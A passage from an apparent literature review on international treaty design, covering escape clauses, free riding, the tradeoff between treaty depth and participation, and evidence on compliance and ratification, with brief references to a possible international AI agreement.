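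All of these devices have to be self-enforcing, since governments will pay or wait only if cheating would leave them worse off. Bagwell and Staiger found that less patient governments may have to agree on weaker obligations, in the form of higher maximum tariffs, because they would cheat on stricter ones. Very impatient governments may be unable to sustain any agreement. Treaties may therefore also demand little because the available punishments are too weak to uphold stricter obligations, in which case stronger enforcement would allow a deeper treaty.

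### Checking whether the emergency is real

Treaty partners can also investigate whether an emergency is real. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models a treaty in which a government may choose any tariff up to a cap but must prove that it has an emergency before going higher. Proof is expensive. The model rules out payments between governments, so there is no compensation.

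An investigation can prevent false claims even when a fee of the same size would be too small to deter them. Suppose that in the earlier example a state had to spend 3 on an investigation to use the clause. A fee of 3 would not deter false claims, since escaping in a normal year saves 4. But if the investigation reliably exposes false claims, a state in a normal year gains nothing by making one. The treaty would be worth 54 − 3 = 51.

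If proof takes a lot of resources, it makes sense to require it only where a government's actions do serious harm to others. Beshkar and Bond predict stricter tariff caps and more frequent emergency claims for products where the importing country has market power, meaning it buys enough to push down world prices and hurt foreign exporters. For other products, a high cap that leaves the government free to choose its tariff takes fewer resources than requiring proof. As predicted, WTO data for 1996–2009 show that countries had lower caps and used safeguards more often for products where they had more market power.

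WTO members rely far more on the room to raise tariffs up to their caps than on emergency clauses. Beshkar and Bond examined about 416,000 combinations of country and product from 106 members. In 2007, tariffs were below the cap in 54 percent of them, though these accounted for only 22 percent of imports by value. Between 1995 and 2010, governments opened safeguard investigations in 0.4 percent of the combinations. Much of the trade system's flexibility therefore comes from caps set above the tariffs governments charge, which a count of escape clauses would not include.

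The model also predicts that caps will be stricter when emergencies are easier to prove, because governments then need less room for ordinary years. Beshkar and Bond cite a finding by Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt that countries with antidumping laws are more likely to join the WTO and have lower caps. This finding fits the prediction if such laws make emergencies easier to prove, though countries that adopt them may differ in other ways.

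Requiring proof also helps when an escape clause itself creates the pressure to use it, a possibility that most of these models assume away. Buzard's *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* drops the assumption that political shocks come from outside the model. If lobbies know that strong pressure will bring them protection, they will exert more of it, and the clause will no longer provide flexibility for real shocks. Buzard argues that this explains why the WTO's safeguards depend on measurable economic indicators, such as a surge in imports, which are harder for a lobby to manufacture than political outrage.

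### What happened to compensation in the trade system

Rosendorff and Milner support their claim about costs by comparing how often the escape clause and antidumping rules are used. In the United States, firms' escape clause filings never averaged more than eleven a year, while antidumping and similar filings peaked at an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s. Governments worldwide used antidumping rules more than two thousand times after 1970, far more often than the escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner attribute the difference mainly to compensation, which the escape clause required and antidumping rules did not.

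This explanation fits poorly with Krzysztof Pelc's finding that compensation and retaliation had become trivial by 1994. A strong deterrent would make compensation rare because few governments would use the clause, but they still used it about three times a year in the final decade and seldom paid compensation. The burden of proof seems a better explanation, since the escape clause, as Rosendorff and Milner themselves note, required stronger evidence of harm to domestic industry than any other safeguard.

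Later experience also suggests that compensation was not the main burden of using the escape clause. The WTO's safeguards agreement removed the right to retaliate for the first three years of a safeguard that meets certain conditions. Rosendorff and Milner saw this as a rational attempt to draw governments back to the escape clause by making it less burdensome. But Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, found that governments still made little use of it, even though the new rules had reduced the compensation they owed. They still had to hold an investigation, and other members could challenge its findings, as several did over American steel safeguards in 2002.

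Pelc (2016), in *The Great Recession and Beyond*, argues that governments value constraints on the use of escape clauses. Loosely worded exceptions in international law have tended to fall into disuse rather than be abused. The trade system's national security exception has few conditions, yet Pelc observed that governments avoided it even when that meant being found in violation. A government that uses an open-ended exception looks like it is cheating, because it has not gone through a demanding procedure that could show others its emergency is real. In 2018, however, the United States invoked the security exception to defend its steel tariffs.

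Pelc (2016), in *The Bad News*, concludes that unconstrained flexibility acts like a tax on trade even if nobody uses it, because exporters are less willing to invest in selling to a country if they know its government could raise tariffs at any time.

### Pauses that cannot be undone

These models make strong assumptions. Rosendorff and Milner's model has only two countries, and each can see whether the other has paid. Their most important assumption is that one period of non-compliance can be undone. In their model, a government that uses the clause returns to low barriers the following year, and its partner is no worse off from then on. This is roughly true of tariffs, although some exporters may go out of business in the meantime.

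Suppose instead that a single year without restraint in the example harms the partner by 10 every year from then on. The total harm is 10 / 0.1 = 100, but no state would pay more than 48.6 to stay in the treaty. No workable fee could cover that harm, so the partner might reasonably refuse to allow any pauses. A pause in an AI agreement could have this effect if it let one country gain a lasting lead.

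Irreversible harm may also explain why arms control treaties such as the SALT agreements rarely have escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner observe that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had none either. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control, since the public is less involved and the military often helps negotiate the terms. But governments would also avoid escape clauses if they feared that a rival could use a short pause to build weapons it would then keep. Some of these treaties allowed withdrawal instead, which frees both sides to respond. Under an escape clause, a state would still be bound by its own duties while its rival paused one.

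## Models of the tradeoff between depth and participation

Rosendorff and Milner model a treaty between two countries, where neither can leave the work to others. When a treaty protects a good that many states share, such as the ozone layer, a state can stay out and benefit from the members' efforts without matching them, because members cannot withhold the benefit from outsiders. A state will join only if membership leaves it better off than this free riding.

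### Why only three of twenty states stay

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) models treaties that no outside body can enforce, a subject Barrett returned to in the book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). In the model, states choose whether to join, members do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. Barrett concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

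In a simple model, each of 20 identical states chooses an effort q, which gives every state a benefit of q and lowers its own payoff by q²/2. A state acting alone counts only its own benefit, so it chooses an effort of 1. Total effort is then 20, and each state gets 20 − 0.5 = 19.5. If all 20 did what was best for the group, each would choose an effort of 20. Total effort would be 400, and each state would get 400 − 200 = 200.

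In a treaty with k members, each member counts the benefit to all k of them and contributes k. If one leaves, it cuts its own effort to 1. The others cut theirs only from k to k − 1, because they have one fewer member to consider. A member therefore stays if

k² + (20 − k) − k²/2 ≥ (k − 1)² + (21 − k) − 1/2,

where the left side is its value from staying and the right side its value from leaving. This simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so no treaty with more than three members can last. In a treaty of four, each member gets 24 but would get 25.5 by leaving. With three members, total effort is 26, barely more than without a treaty.

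The limit of three members doesn't depend on how many states there are. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) shows that it doesn't depend on the size of the benefits or costs either, as long as benefits rise linearly with effort and costs rise with the square of effort. Other benefit and cost functions can support larger treaties.

The model assumes that members always comply, which amounts to perfect enforcement, yet 17 of the 20 states stay out. Heavier penalties for breach would not bring them in, since a state can avoid those penalties by not joining.

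### Asking members for less

Members could instead agree to do only part of what would be best for the group. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, worked out what happens if they do a fraction α of it, an idea that Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty may pay!*, developed further. Each member of a treaty with k members now contributes αk. It stays if

α²k² − 4αk + 2α + 1 ≤ 0, so k ≤ (2 + √(3 − 2α)) / α.

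At α = 1, this again gives 3 members. At α = 1/2 it gives 6.8, so 6 stay, and at α = 1/4 it gives 14.3, so 14 stay.

| What members do | Members | Effort per member | Total effort by all 20 | Value to a member | Value to an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treaty | 0 | – | 20 | – | 19.5 |
| All of what is best for the group | 3 | 3 | 26 | 21.5 | 25.5 |
| One half | 6 | 3 | 32 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
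| One quarter | 14 | 3.5 | 55 | 48.9 | 54.5 |
| 18 percent | 20 | 3.6 | 72 | 65.5 | – |
| Full cooperation, which is not stable | 20 | 20 | 400 | 200 | – |

The modest treaties achieve more than the ambitious one because more states join. Each member contributes at least as much as it would under the ambitious treaty, so the modest treaties are no shallower. They are modest only compared with what a larger group could achieve.

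Once all 20 states have joined, however, lowering the duty further only reduces effort. The condition also implies that no member will contribute more than about 3.7, however many states join. Even the best modest treaty therefore achieves 72 out of a possible 400. Finus proved more generally that a modest treaty never reaches the full cooperative result.

A small concession may also fail to attract new members. If three states already have an ambitious treaty, each outsider gets a payoff of 25.5. Lowering α to 0.79 would make a treaty of four stable, but the fourth state would get only about 23.7 and so have no reason to join. Finus calculated that outsiders would not gain by joining until members lowered α to 0.65, which is low enough for a treaty of five.

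The exact numbers depend on how modesty is defined. In Harstad's version, members count their own benefit fully and the other members' benefit at a discount. If they count half of the others' benefit, five states join, and if they count only a quarter, nine join. Each member contributes 3 in both cases, so total effort rises from 30 to 38. Barrett later argued, using a somewhat weaker standard of rationality, that countries will often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty that every state joins.

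### What the others do when one state stays out

The limit of three members depends on the assumption that when one state leaves, the others continue the treaty with slightly less effort. If a single departure ended the treaty, all 20 states would stay, because each would receive a payoff of 200 by staying and 19.5 by leaving.

Negotiators can try to create this threat with a minimum-participation rule, under which a treaty takes effect only once a set number of states have joined. Suppose the rule requires all 20 states to join and one refuses. The other 19 would each get 19.5 if they kept to the rule and 181.5 if they went ahead without the holdout. The holdout can expect them to drop the rule, and it would then get 361.5 by free riding.

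*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) builds this objection into a model in which a threat works only if the states carrying it out would not prefer, as a group, to renegotiate. Suppose 150 states can each pay 149 to give every state a benefit of 1. If all pay, each gains 1. If one stops, the others gain nothing by continuing, so they can credibly threaten to stop too. If each state instead pays 4 to give every state a benefit of 3, any two states gain by cooperating. They would therefore carry on whatever the rest did, and the rest can free ride. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's states can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it.

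Most treaties end up with more members than their minimum-participation rule requires. Barrett took this as a sign that such rules mainly help states coordinate and do less to deter free riding.

Barrett also argued that free riding limits cooperation more than cheating does. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a threat that keeps states from leaving will also keep them from cheating. Harstad considers cheating arguably the harder problem, because a cheater benefits from the others' full effort until they notice. In the example with all 20 states cooperating fully, a member that cheats gets 380.5 in the first year, compared with 361.5 if it had openly stayed out. Most of the temptation to cheat thus comes from escaping the duty to cooperate, which a state can do lawfully by staying out, and a fine for breach does not reduce that part.

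The pessimistic results also depend on the assumption that a state thinks only one step ahead. A member of a five-state treaty might foresee that if it left, another would follow, because a four-state treaty is not stable. The treaty would shrink to three, and the first state to leave would get 25.5, less than the 27.5 it gets by staying. Harstad describes how the same reasoning can support much larger groups. In the example, it makes treaties of 8, 12 and 18 members stable, and with 18 members total effort would be 326. Whether free riding ruins a treaty therefore depends heavily on what governments expect others to do after the first departure, and modellers have to assume those expectations.

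### Making it worse to stay outside

Non-party measures make staying outside a treaty less attractive. In the example, a treaty whose k members do all that is best for the group must make leaving worse by (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. For 20 members this is 161.5, or 8.5 from each of the 19 states that remain. If the treaty requires only half as much effort, the required penalty falls to 31 in total. Total effort is still 200, compared with at most 72 under a weaker duty without a penalty. Combining a weaker duty with a penalty for outsiders can therefore sustain participation with a much smaller penalty than a full duty would require.

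The example ignores the trade that members also lose when they impose the penalty. Finus doubted that countries would shut a state out of a trade agreement merely because it had not signed an environmental one, and noted that most reported cases of such linkage were bilateral. Barrett observed that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change lacked the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members. Researchers have also tested trade linkage in experiments.

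### One duty for all or a different duty for each

All 20 states in the example want the same thing. When states differ, a reluctant member can also weaken the treaty for everyone else. In a 1998 model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, members vote on a single policy that applies to all of them. The three argued that a few committed states should begin with a deep treaty and admit others once they are willing to accept its terms.

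Suppose eleven states want to emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 units of pollution. If all of them join a treaty and the median member decides, the limit is 6. If only the five cleanest join, the limit is 3. But the broad treaty cuts total pollution from 66 to 51, assuming that the cleaner states don't start to pollute more, while the narrow one cuts it only to 63. Starting with the narrow treaty does better only if the outsiders later accept its limit. If all of them do, pollution falls to 30.

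The broad treaty might never exist, though, because a state outvoted on its terms can refuse to sign it, as Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* Gilligan's main objection is to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If states may accept different pollution limits, committed states have no reason to relax theirs when a reluctant one joins, because the reluctant state wants leniency for itself and would rather the others polluted less.

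Gilligan illustrates this with five states. Without a treaty, four would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. If all five join and may have different limits, the fifth cuts its emissions to 1.34 and total pollution falls to 2.18. If the other four leave the fifth state out, total pollution is 3.47, and three of those four cut less than they would with the fifth state in the treaty.

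But the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty. It joins only because Gilligan's bargaining rule requires every invited state to agree before any treaty takes effect, so refusing just prolongs the negotiations. Gilligan admits that this assumption removes free riding from the model. Giving states different duties therefore solves the problem of reluctant members but not Barrett's free-riding problem, which arises even when all states want the same thing.

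Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same deal gives some states larger incentives than they need to comply, while tailoring a separate bilateral deal to each state multiplies the negotiating work.

The tradeoff may also change over a treaty's life. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it exists when a large and varied group of states first negotiates a trade agreement, but they don't expect it in follow-up agreements.

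### Treaty length and weak enforcement

The duration of a treaty can also discourage free riding. In Battaglini and Harstad's (2016) model, which Harstad summarises, states agree on emissions but each decides how much to invest in green technology. A state that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to cut more in the next negotiation. States that expect a new negotiation soon therefore invest little.

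Countries invest little under a short treaty, so if every expected member joins, the members sign a long one. If one country stays out, the members may prefer a short treaty so that it can join the next one. Low investment then keeps emissions high, which hurts the free rider as well as the members. To avoid this, the country may join at the start, in which case the members never need the short treaty.

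In this model, a member is better off staying as long as membership does not exceed

3 + 2δ / (χ − δ).

Here δ is how much states value the next period relative to this one, and χ compares the cost of green technology with the cost of using less energy. If δ is 0.9, up to 21 states can join when χ is 1, but only four when χ is 2. The remaining members must also prefer to wait for the missing state, which they do in both cases. But Eichner and Kollenbach found that treaties stay small if the order of decisions removes the underinvestment.

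In this model, a short treaty term serves as a threat rather than a way to cope with uncertainty, because states get the long treaty only if they participate.

Battaglini and Harstad's *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2020) attributes weak enforcement to domestic politics. A government facing an election may promise more in a treaty than it otherwise would, with penalties too weak to ensure that a later government complies. The election then matters more to voters who care about the treaty. If so, some treaties have weak penalties because the governments that wrote them preferred them that way, not because they had to win over reluctant states.

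### When two states matter more than the rest

The number of members is a poor guide to what a treaty achieves when two states hold most of the capability, as the United States and China do in advanced AI. Suppose 18 of the 20 states in the first example merge into two great powers of nine states each, leaving two small states. Each power counts the benefit to all nine of its parts, so total effort is already 164 without a treaty. A treaty between the two powers raises it to 326. A treaty between one power and both small states has three members instead of two, but raises total effort to only 202.

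Free riding is also less of a problem here. If either power leaves, the other halves its own effort, and each one's payoff falls from 1,476 to 1,111.5. This fits Barrett's finding that two players can always sustain cooperation if they are patient enough.

But both powers have to want the good. Suppose one of them values each unit of effort only a third as much as the other. Leaving the small states aside, its payoff without a treaty is 283.5, because the other power already does a lot on its own. No treaty with equal duties would give it more than 162, so it would refuse them all. Both powers would gain from a treaty that required 60 units of effort from the less concerned power and 108 from the other. Gilligan's argument for different duties therefore applies even with only two members.

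These models leave out rivalry. They treat a state's restraint as a benefit to everyone and assume that a state that stays out gains only the effort it saves. If staying out could also help it overtake a rival, the treaty would have to offer it more to join, and the rival might refuse to hold back alone even for a short time. Outside pressure would also be weaker. Nineteen states can each impose a small penalty on one outsider, but a great power that penalises its only rival has to bear most of the lost trade itself.

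## The argument that high compliance reflects shallow promises

The models above assume that states break treaties when they benefit from doing so. In the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists challenged this assumption, having found that states mostly kept their treaties even though few treaties punished violations. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity to keep their promises, and social or economic changes beyond their control. They thought a treaty needed an acceptable level of compliance rather than a perfect one.

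Members of this group saw little use in punishment. They argued that it makes no sense against a government that never meant to cheat, that only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, mostly against weak countries, and that retaliation can provoke more retaliation. They preferred to settle disputes by discussion, offer technical and financial help, and make each state's behaviour easier to observe, since a state expects to gain less from a breach if it expects others to discover it.

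If this view is right, negotiators can drop the penalties that keep reluctant states away and lose very little. Downs and colleagues, who called its proponents the managerial school, agreed that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but denied that this made enforcement unnecessary.

### From high compliance to shallow treaties

Their argument has four premises:

1. States choose which treaties to write, and they rarely put much effort into negotiating one that they expect members to keep breaking.
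2. Compliance would therefore be high if states kept every kind of promise, but also if they made only easy ones, and compliance rates cannot show which is true.
3. Where each state gains by cheating on the others, a deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting and so needs heavier punishment.
4. Most existing treaties require little more than states would have done anyway.

It follows that weak enforcement may be enough for the treaties states have now but not for deeper ones.

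Downs and colleagues illustrated the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn rather than Mahler. Measuring compliance without considering a treaty's depth is like counting mistakes without considering the difficulty of the music.

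Whaling is an example. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, notes that for most of their history the whaling treaties set total quotas close to what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance seemed nearly perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures.

### Why deeper treaties need heavier punishment

The third premise rests on a model of two states that each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. If one state cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods. Each state values the next period's gains at 95 percent of this period's, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent.

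Downs and colleagues found that, in this model, a punishment lasting two periods is enough to support a 5 percent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent punishment cannot support a cut above 37.19 percent.

The limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Without a treaty, each state charges the tariff that suits it best. A small cut from that tariff costs it almost nothing, but each further point costs more than the last. If both states double their cuts, the amount each saves by cheating therefore roughly quadruples, while the benefit it gets from its partner's cut only roughly doubles.

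A simpler example shows the effect. Suppose a cut of x points is worth x a year to each state, and a cheater gains an extra x²/3 in the year before its partner responds. Cheating does not pay if

x²/3 ≤ x × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ),

where n is the number of years the partner then abandons the treaty.

| Tariff cut (points) | Yearly benefit of the treaty | One-time gain from cheating | Years of punishment needed |
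| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 8.3 | 2 |
| 15 | 15 | 75 | 6 |
| 30 | 30 | 300 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 833 | 41 |
| More than 57 | More than 57 | More than 1,083 | No length is enough |

Adding more years eventually stops helping because states care little about the distant future. Losing 1 a year forever, starting next year, is only as bad as losing 19 today.

A cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, but the punishment does not have to match the harm to the victim or come from a central body. Downs and colleagues suspected that the most effective enforcement would come from states acting separately, for instance by retaliating on another issue. Their model therefore supports heavy penalties for deep treaties but gives no reason to make those penalties automatic.

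### Arms, warships and tankers

To show that most treaties are shallow, Downs and colleagues looked first at US arms control agreements since 1945. The interim SALT agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side had already built or begun to build, and it let both sides add missiles on submarines. SALT II reduced launchers and bombers, but it let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 percent by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. These limits closely matched what both sides already planned to build. Downs and colleagues also considered the ozone treaty shallow.

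They then looked for areas where cooperation had deepened over time, since their theory predicts that enforcement grows with it. European governments strengthened the European Court of Justice's power to monitor and punish violations when they deepened integration in the Maastricht Treaty. Trade followed the same pattern when the WTO introduced more automatic procedures. Both cases fit the theory, though governments that already wanted closer ties may simply have found deeper commitments and stronger enforcement easier to accept.

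The managerial school also had an explanation for breaches, and Downs and colleagues tested it against treaties that members had often broken. Selection effects should distort this evidence less, because treaties that give members an incentive to cheat will account for a disproportionate share of breaches.

The main example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of the leading naval powers between the world wars. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons under a rule that allowed 33,000. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Unclear wording does not explain the oversized cruisers, though it did allow honest disagreement about which fortifications the treaty banned, because terms such as "naval base" were undefined. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, but better monitoring would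 have solved only part of the problem, because domestic politics kept them from responding effectively to the violations they knew about.

One of the managerial school's favourite cases was oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, treaty limits on tankers' oil discharges at sea had little effect, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Almost all tankers complied, even though the tanks reduced cargo space. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could now detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. But missing tanks are also much easier to detect than discharges at sea, so the case does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The penalty also fell on shipowners, which governments may find easier to accept than a penalty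 on themselves.

### Deep treaties without penalties

Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War do not fit the argument well, because they made deep cuts without providing for punishment. The INF treaty eliminated intermediate- and shorter-range missiles, the CFE treaty sharply reduced conventional forces in Europe, and START cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent.

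Downs and colleagues replied that these treaties may be shallower than they look. The cuts were deep compared with what the Soviet Union had been doing, but the Soviet political system no longer existed. They argued that nobody would measure NATO's depth by comparing Germany's behaviour in the alliance with its behaviour during the Second World War.

This answer works better for START, signed in 1991, than for the INF treaty, signed in 1987, when the Soviet Union was still intact. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since one can say that the members of almost any deep treaty had already changed their minds. A better answer comes from the model itself. A state that caught its rival cheating on one of these treaties could have punished it by rearming, even if the treaty does not mention that punishment.

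The claim that most treaties are shallow is subject to the same uncertainty about what states would have done without them. Raustiala notes that economic collapse in the former Soviet states produced perfect compliance with many environmental treaties, because pollution fell with output. Those treaties look deep when judged against emissions at signing.

Shallow treaties can also become deeper. Downs and colleagues accepted that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but doubted that it would get much further without stronger enforcement. They also conceded that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics had done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Such changes can reduce the temptation to cheat, so a deep treaty no longer needs much punishment. Negotiators can rarely bring these changes about, but they can write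 penalties into a treaty.

The argument shows that high compliance under weak enforcement is poor evidence for the managerial school's main inference, that deeper treaties could do without penalties. But it does not follow that adding penalties would make treaties deeper. The tariff model covers what would stop two states already in a treaty from cheating, but not whether they would have joined if they had known how severe the punishment would be. As Barrett's models show, a state can avoid any penalty by staying out.

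Governments may also want penalties to be weak. Downs and colleagues suggested that political leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when an industry's demand for protection is especially strong.

### Does joining a treaty change what a state does?

The fourth premise implies that members of a treaty would behave much the same if they had not joined. The best-known test concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that have trouble paying their foreign bills. A member that accepts Article VIII promises to let its residents obtain foreign currency for current payments, such as those for imports and interest. A government short of foreign currency has a reason to break this promise. Accepting the article is voluntary and permanent. The IMF offers no direct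 reward for accepting it and rarely punishes violations, so the case tests whether a legal promise has any effect when there is little formal enforcement.

In yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments 26 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the others. But countries that accept the article may differ from the others in many other ways.

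*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) controlled for economic conditions such as growth, reserves and the balance of payments, and found that a country had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments if it had not accepted the IMF's Article VIII and a 69 percent chance if it had. The effect was largest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last restricted payments, and it had disappeared by the sixth year. Simmons attributed the effect to reputation, arguing that investors and traders lose confidence in a government that breaks a legal promise, so markets enforce the article even if the IMF does not.

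von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the IMF usually urges members to sign only after they have removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. Comparing them with other countries is like testing a drug by comparing patients who chose to take it with people who did not. A government that believes in open markets is more likely to sign and also less likely to restrict payments, and this belief does not appear in economic data.

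To deal with this, von Stein estimated signing and payment restrictions in a single statistical model that allowed their unmeasured causes to be correlated. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured traits that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. With this adjustment, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries rather than constraining them. Screening can still be useful, because investors can use a signature to judge which governments are likely to keep payments open.

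Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign a treaty, but that signing may still constrain them when circumstances change. They also argued that a government may lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the improvement before signing is partly an effect of the treaty.

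Simmons and Hopkins's statistical criticism was more damaging. Von Stein's model included a variable that perfectly identified the years after a country had signed, which makes the estimates unreliable. When Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model without adjusting for hidden causes, the effect for a country that had restricted payments the year before rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 percentage points. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

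They then used matching, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 countries that signed. The pairs had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar on most other measures, including two signs of a government's commitment to open markets. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

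That interval is wide, and matching cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured. Also, about two thirds of the matched countries still had restrictions the year before signing, and the IMF generally did not let a country sign while it had them. Some of the 24 points may therefore reflect changes that countries made in order to be allowed to sign, rather than fear of breaking a promise.

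Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, revisited the dispute using a model that allows for hidden causes but makes fewer assumptions about their distribution. They found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points for the countries that signed, and would have reduced it by 10.5 points for those that did not. They took the difference as evidence of screening, since the countries that stayed out would have had to change more. The effect on signatories was smaller than Simmons had estimated but lasted at least ten years.

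This result also depends on a doubtful assumption. To separate the effect of signing from the effects of whatever led countries to sign, Braumoeller and colleagues needed something that influenced whether a country signed but did not otherwise influence its restrictions. They used the article's level of acceptance among other countries, both worldwide and in the same region. Yet Simmons had found that governments are much more likely to restrict payments when their neighbours do. If neighbours that sign also restrict less, their example could lead a country to restrict less whether or not it signs.

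## What treaty statistics show about who joins

Barrett's models raise the question of whether penalties keep states from joining treaties, whereas the dispute over the IMF's Article VIII was about how a commitment affects states that have already made it. If penalties do keep states out, treaties with enforcement terms should have fewer members than similar treaties without them. Most of the statistics on this come from environmental treaties, because many are open to every country and public databases record when each country ratified them.

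### Does enforcement keep states out?

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, compared 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted the countries that had ratified each one by 2006, a number that ranged from 1 to 180. Coders recorded whether each text contained features such as numerical targets or enforcement terms. The researchers adjusted statistically for how long a treaty had been open, its subject, and whether it dealt with a global public good such as a stable climate, the kind of shared benefit in Barrett's models.

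The table compares treaties that have a given feature with otherwise similar treaties that lack it. The confidence intervals are calculated from the study's coefficients and standard errors.

| Feature | Difference in ratifications | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
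| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Aid to any member | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Aid to developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |
| Global public good | −45% | −60% to −25% |

Bernauer and colleagues expected targets, monitoring and enforcement all to deter countries from joining, but only targets did. However, the estimate for enforcement is imprecise and is compatible with enforcement terms reducing a treaty's membership by a fifth or increasing it by two fifths.

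Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the enforcement terms may also have been too weak to worry governments. Their example of a treaty with enforcement is the Kyoto Protocol, which qualifies because of its Subsidiary Body for Implementation. That body reviews how members carry out the treaty but cannot penalise them. The coders tried to grade features by strength instead of recording only whether they were present, but too few treaties fell into each grade and the coding became unreliable.

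This yes-or-no coding leaves out some large differences between treaties. Kyoto and the Montreal Protocol have identical codes on every feature in the model, although only Montreal restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. The model predicts 145 ratifications for Montreal and 64 for Kyoto, but only because Montreal had been open about ten years longer.

Two further results concern how much control states want to keep. Treaties that send disputes to an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice, tended to have more ratifications, while elaborate dispute procedures within the treaty made no significant difference. Treaties that require unanimous decisions, which gives each member a veto, were no more widely ratified than the rest. This is mild evidence against the idea that states join only if they can block decisions they dislike.

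The estimated effect of aid to developing countries looks too large to be caused by aid alone. It implies that aid multiplies ratifications by about 7.5, so the Montreal Protocol would have attracted only about 19 countries without it. A more likely explanation is that negotiators offer aid mainly in treaties they want every country to join, and Bernauer and colleagues admit that they could not correct for this. The effect was also strongest among the poorest countries, so aid may well persuade poor states to join, but it will not persuade the United States.

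### Why a later study found that hard treaties deter

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, found, less reassuringly, that the odds of a country ratifying a treaty in any year before it had joined were 24 percent lower for a "hard" treaty than for a "soft" one. Their data cover 162 countries and 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000. Countries ratify a given treaty in fewer than 1 percent of the years in which they could, so the difference is about 0.1 percentage points a year, though it adds up over time.

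Spilker and Koubi also co-wrote the earlier study with two other researchers, and they reused much of its data. The two results therefore differ because of choices in the analysis.

Spilker and Koubi's most important choice is their definition of a hard treaty, which is one with at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement terms, and a dispute settlement procedure. A treaty can therefore be hard without any enforcement terms. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the convention on desertification and the main treaty on pollution from ships all count as hard solely because of their targets and dispute procedures. In the earlier study, targets also deterred countries from joining, so targets alone could explain the whole result.

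Spilker and Koubi also tried counting a treaty as hard if it had any one of the three features, and then only if it had all three. The result held both times, and they inferred that any of the features is enough to deter ratification. That does not follow, because targets alone could explain both results. Targets are the most common of the features, so most treaties with at least one feature will have targets, and every treaty with all three has them.

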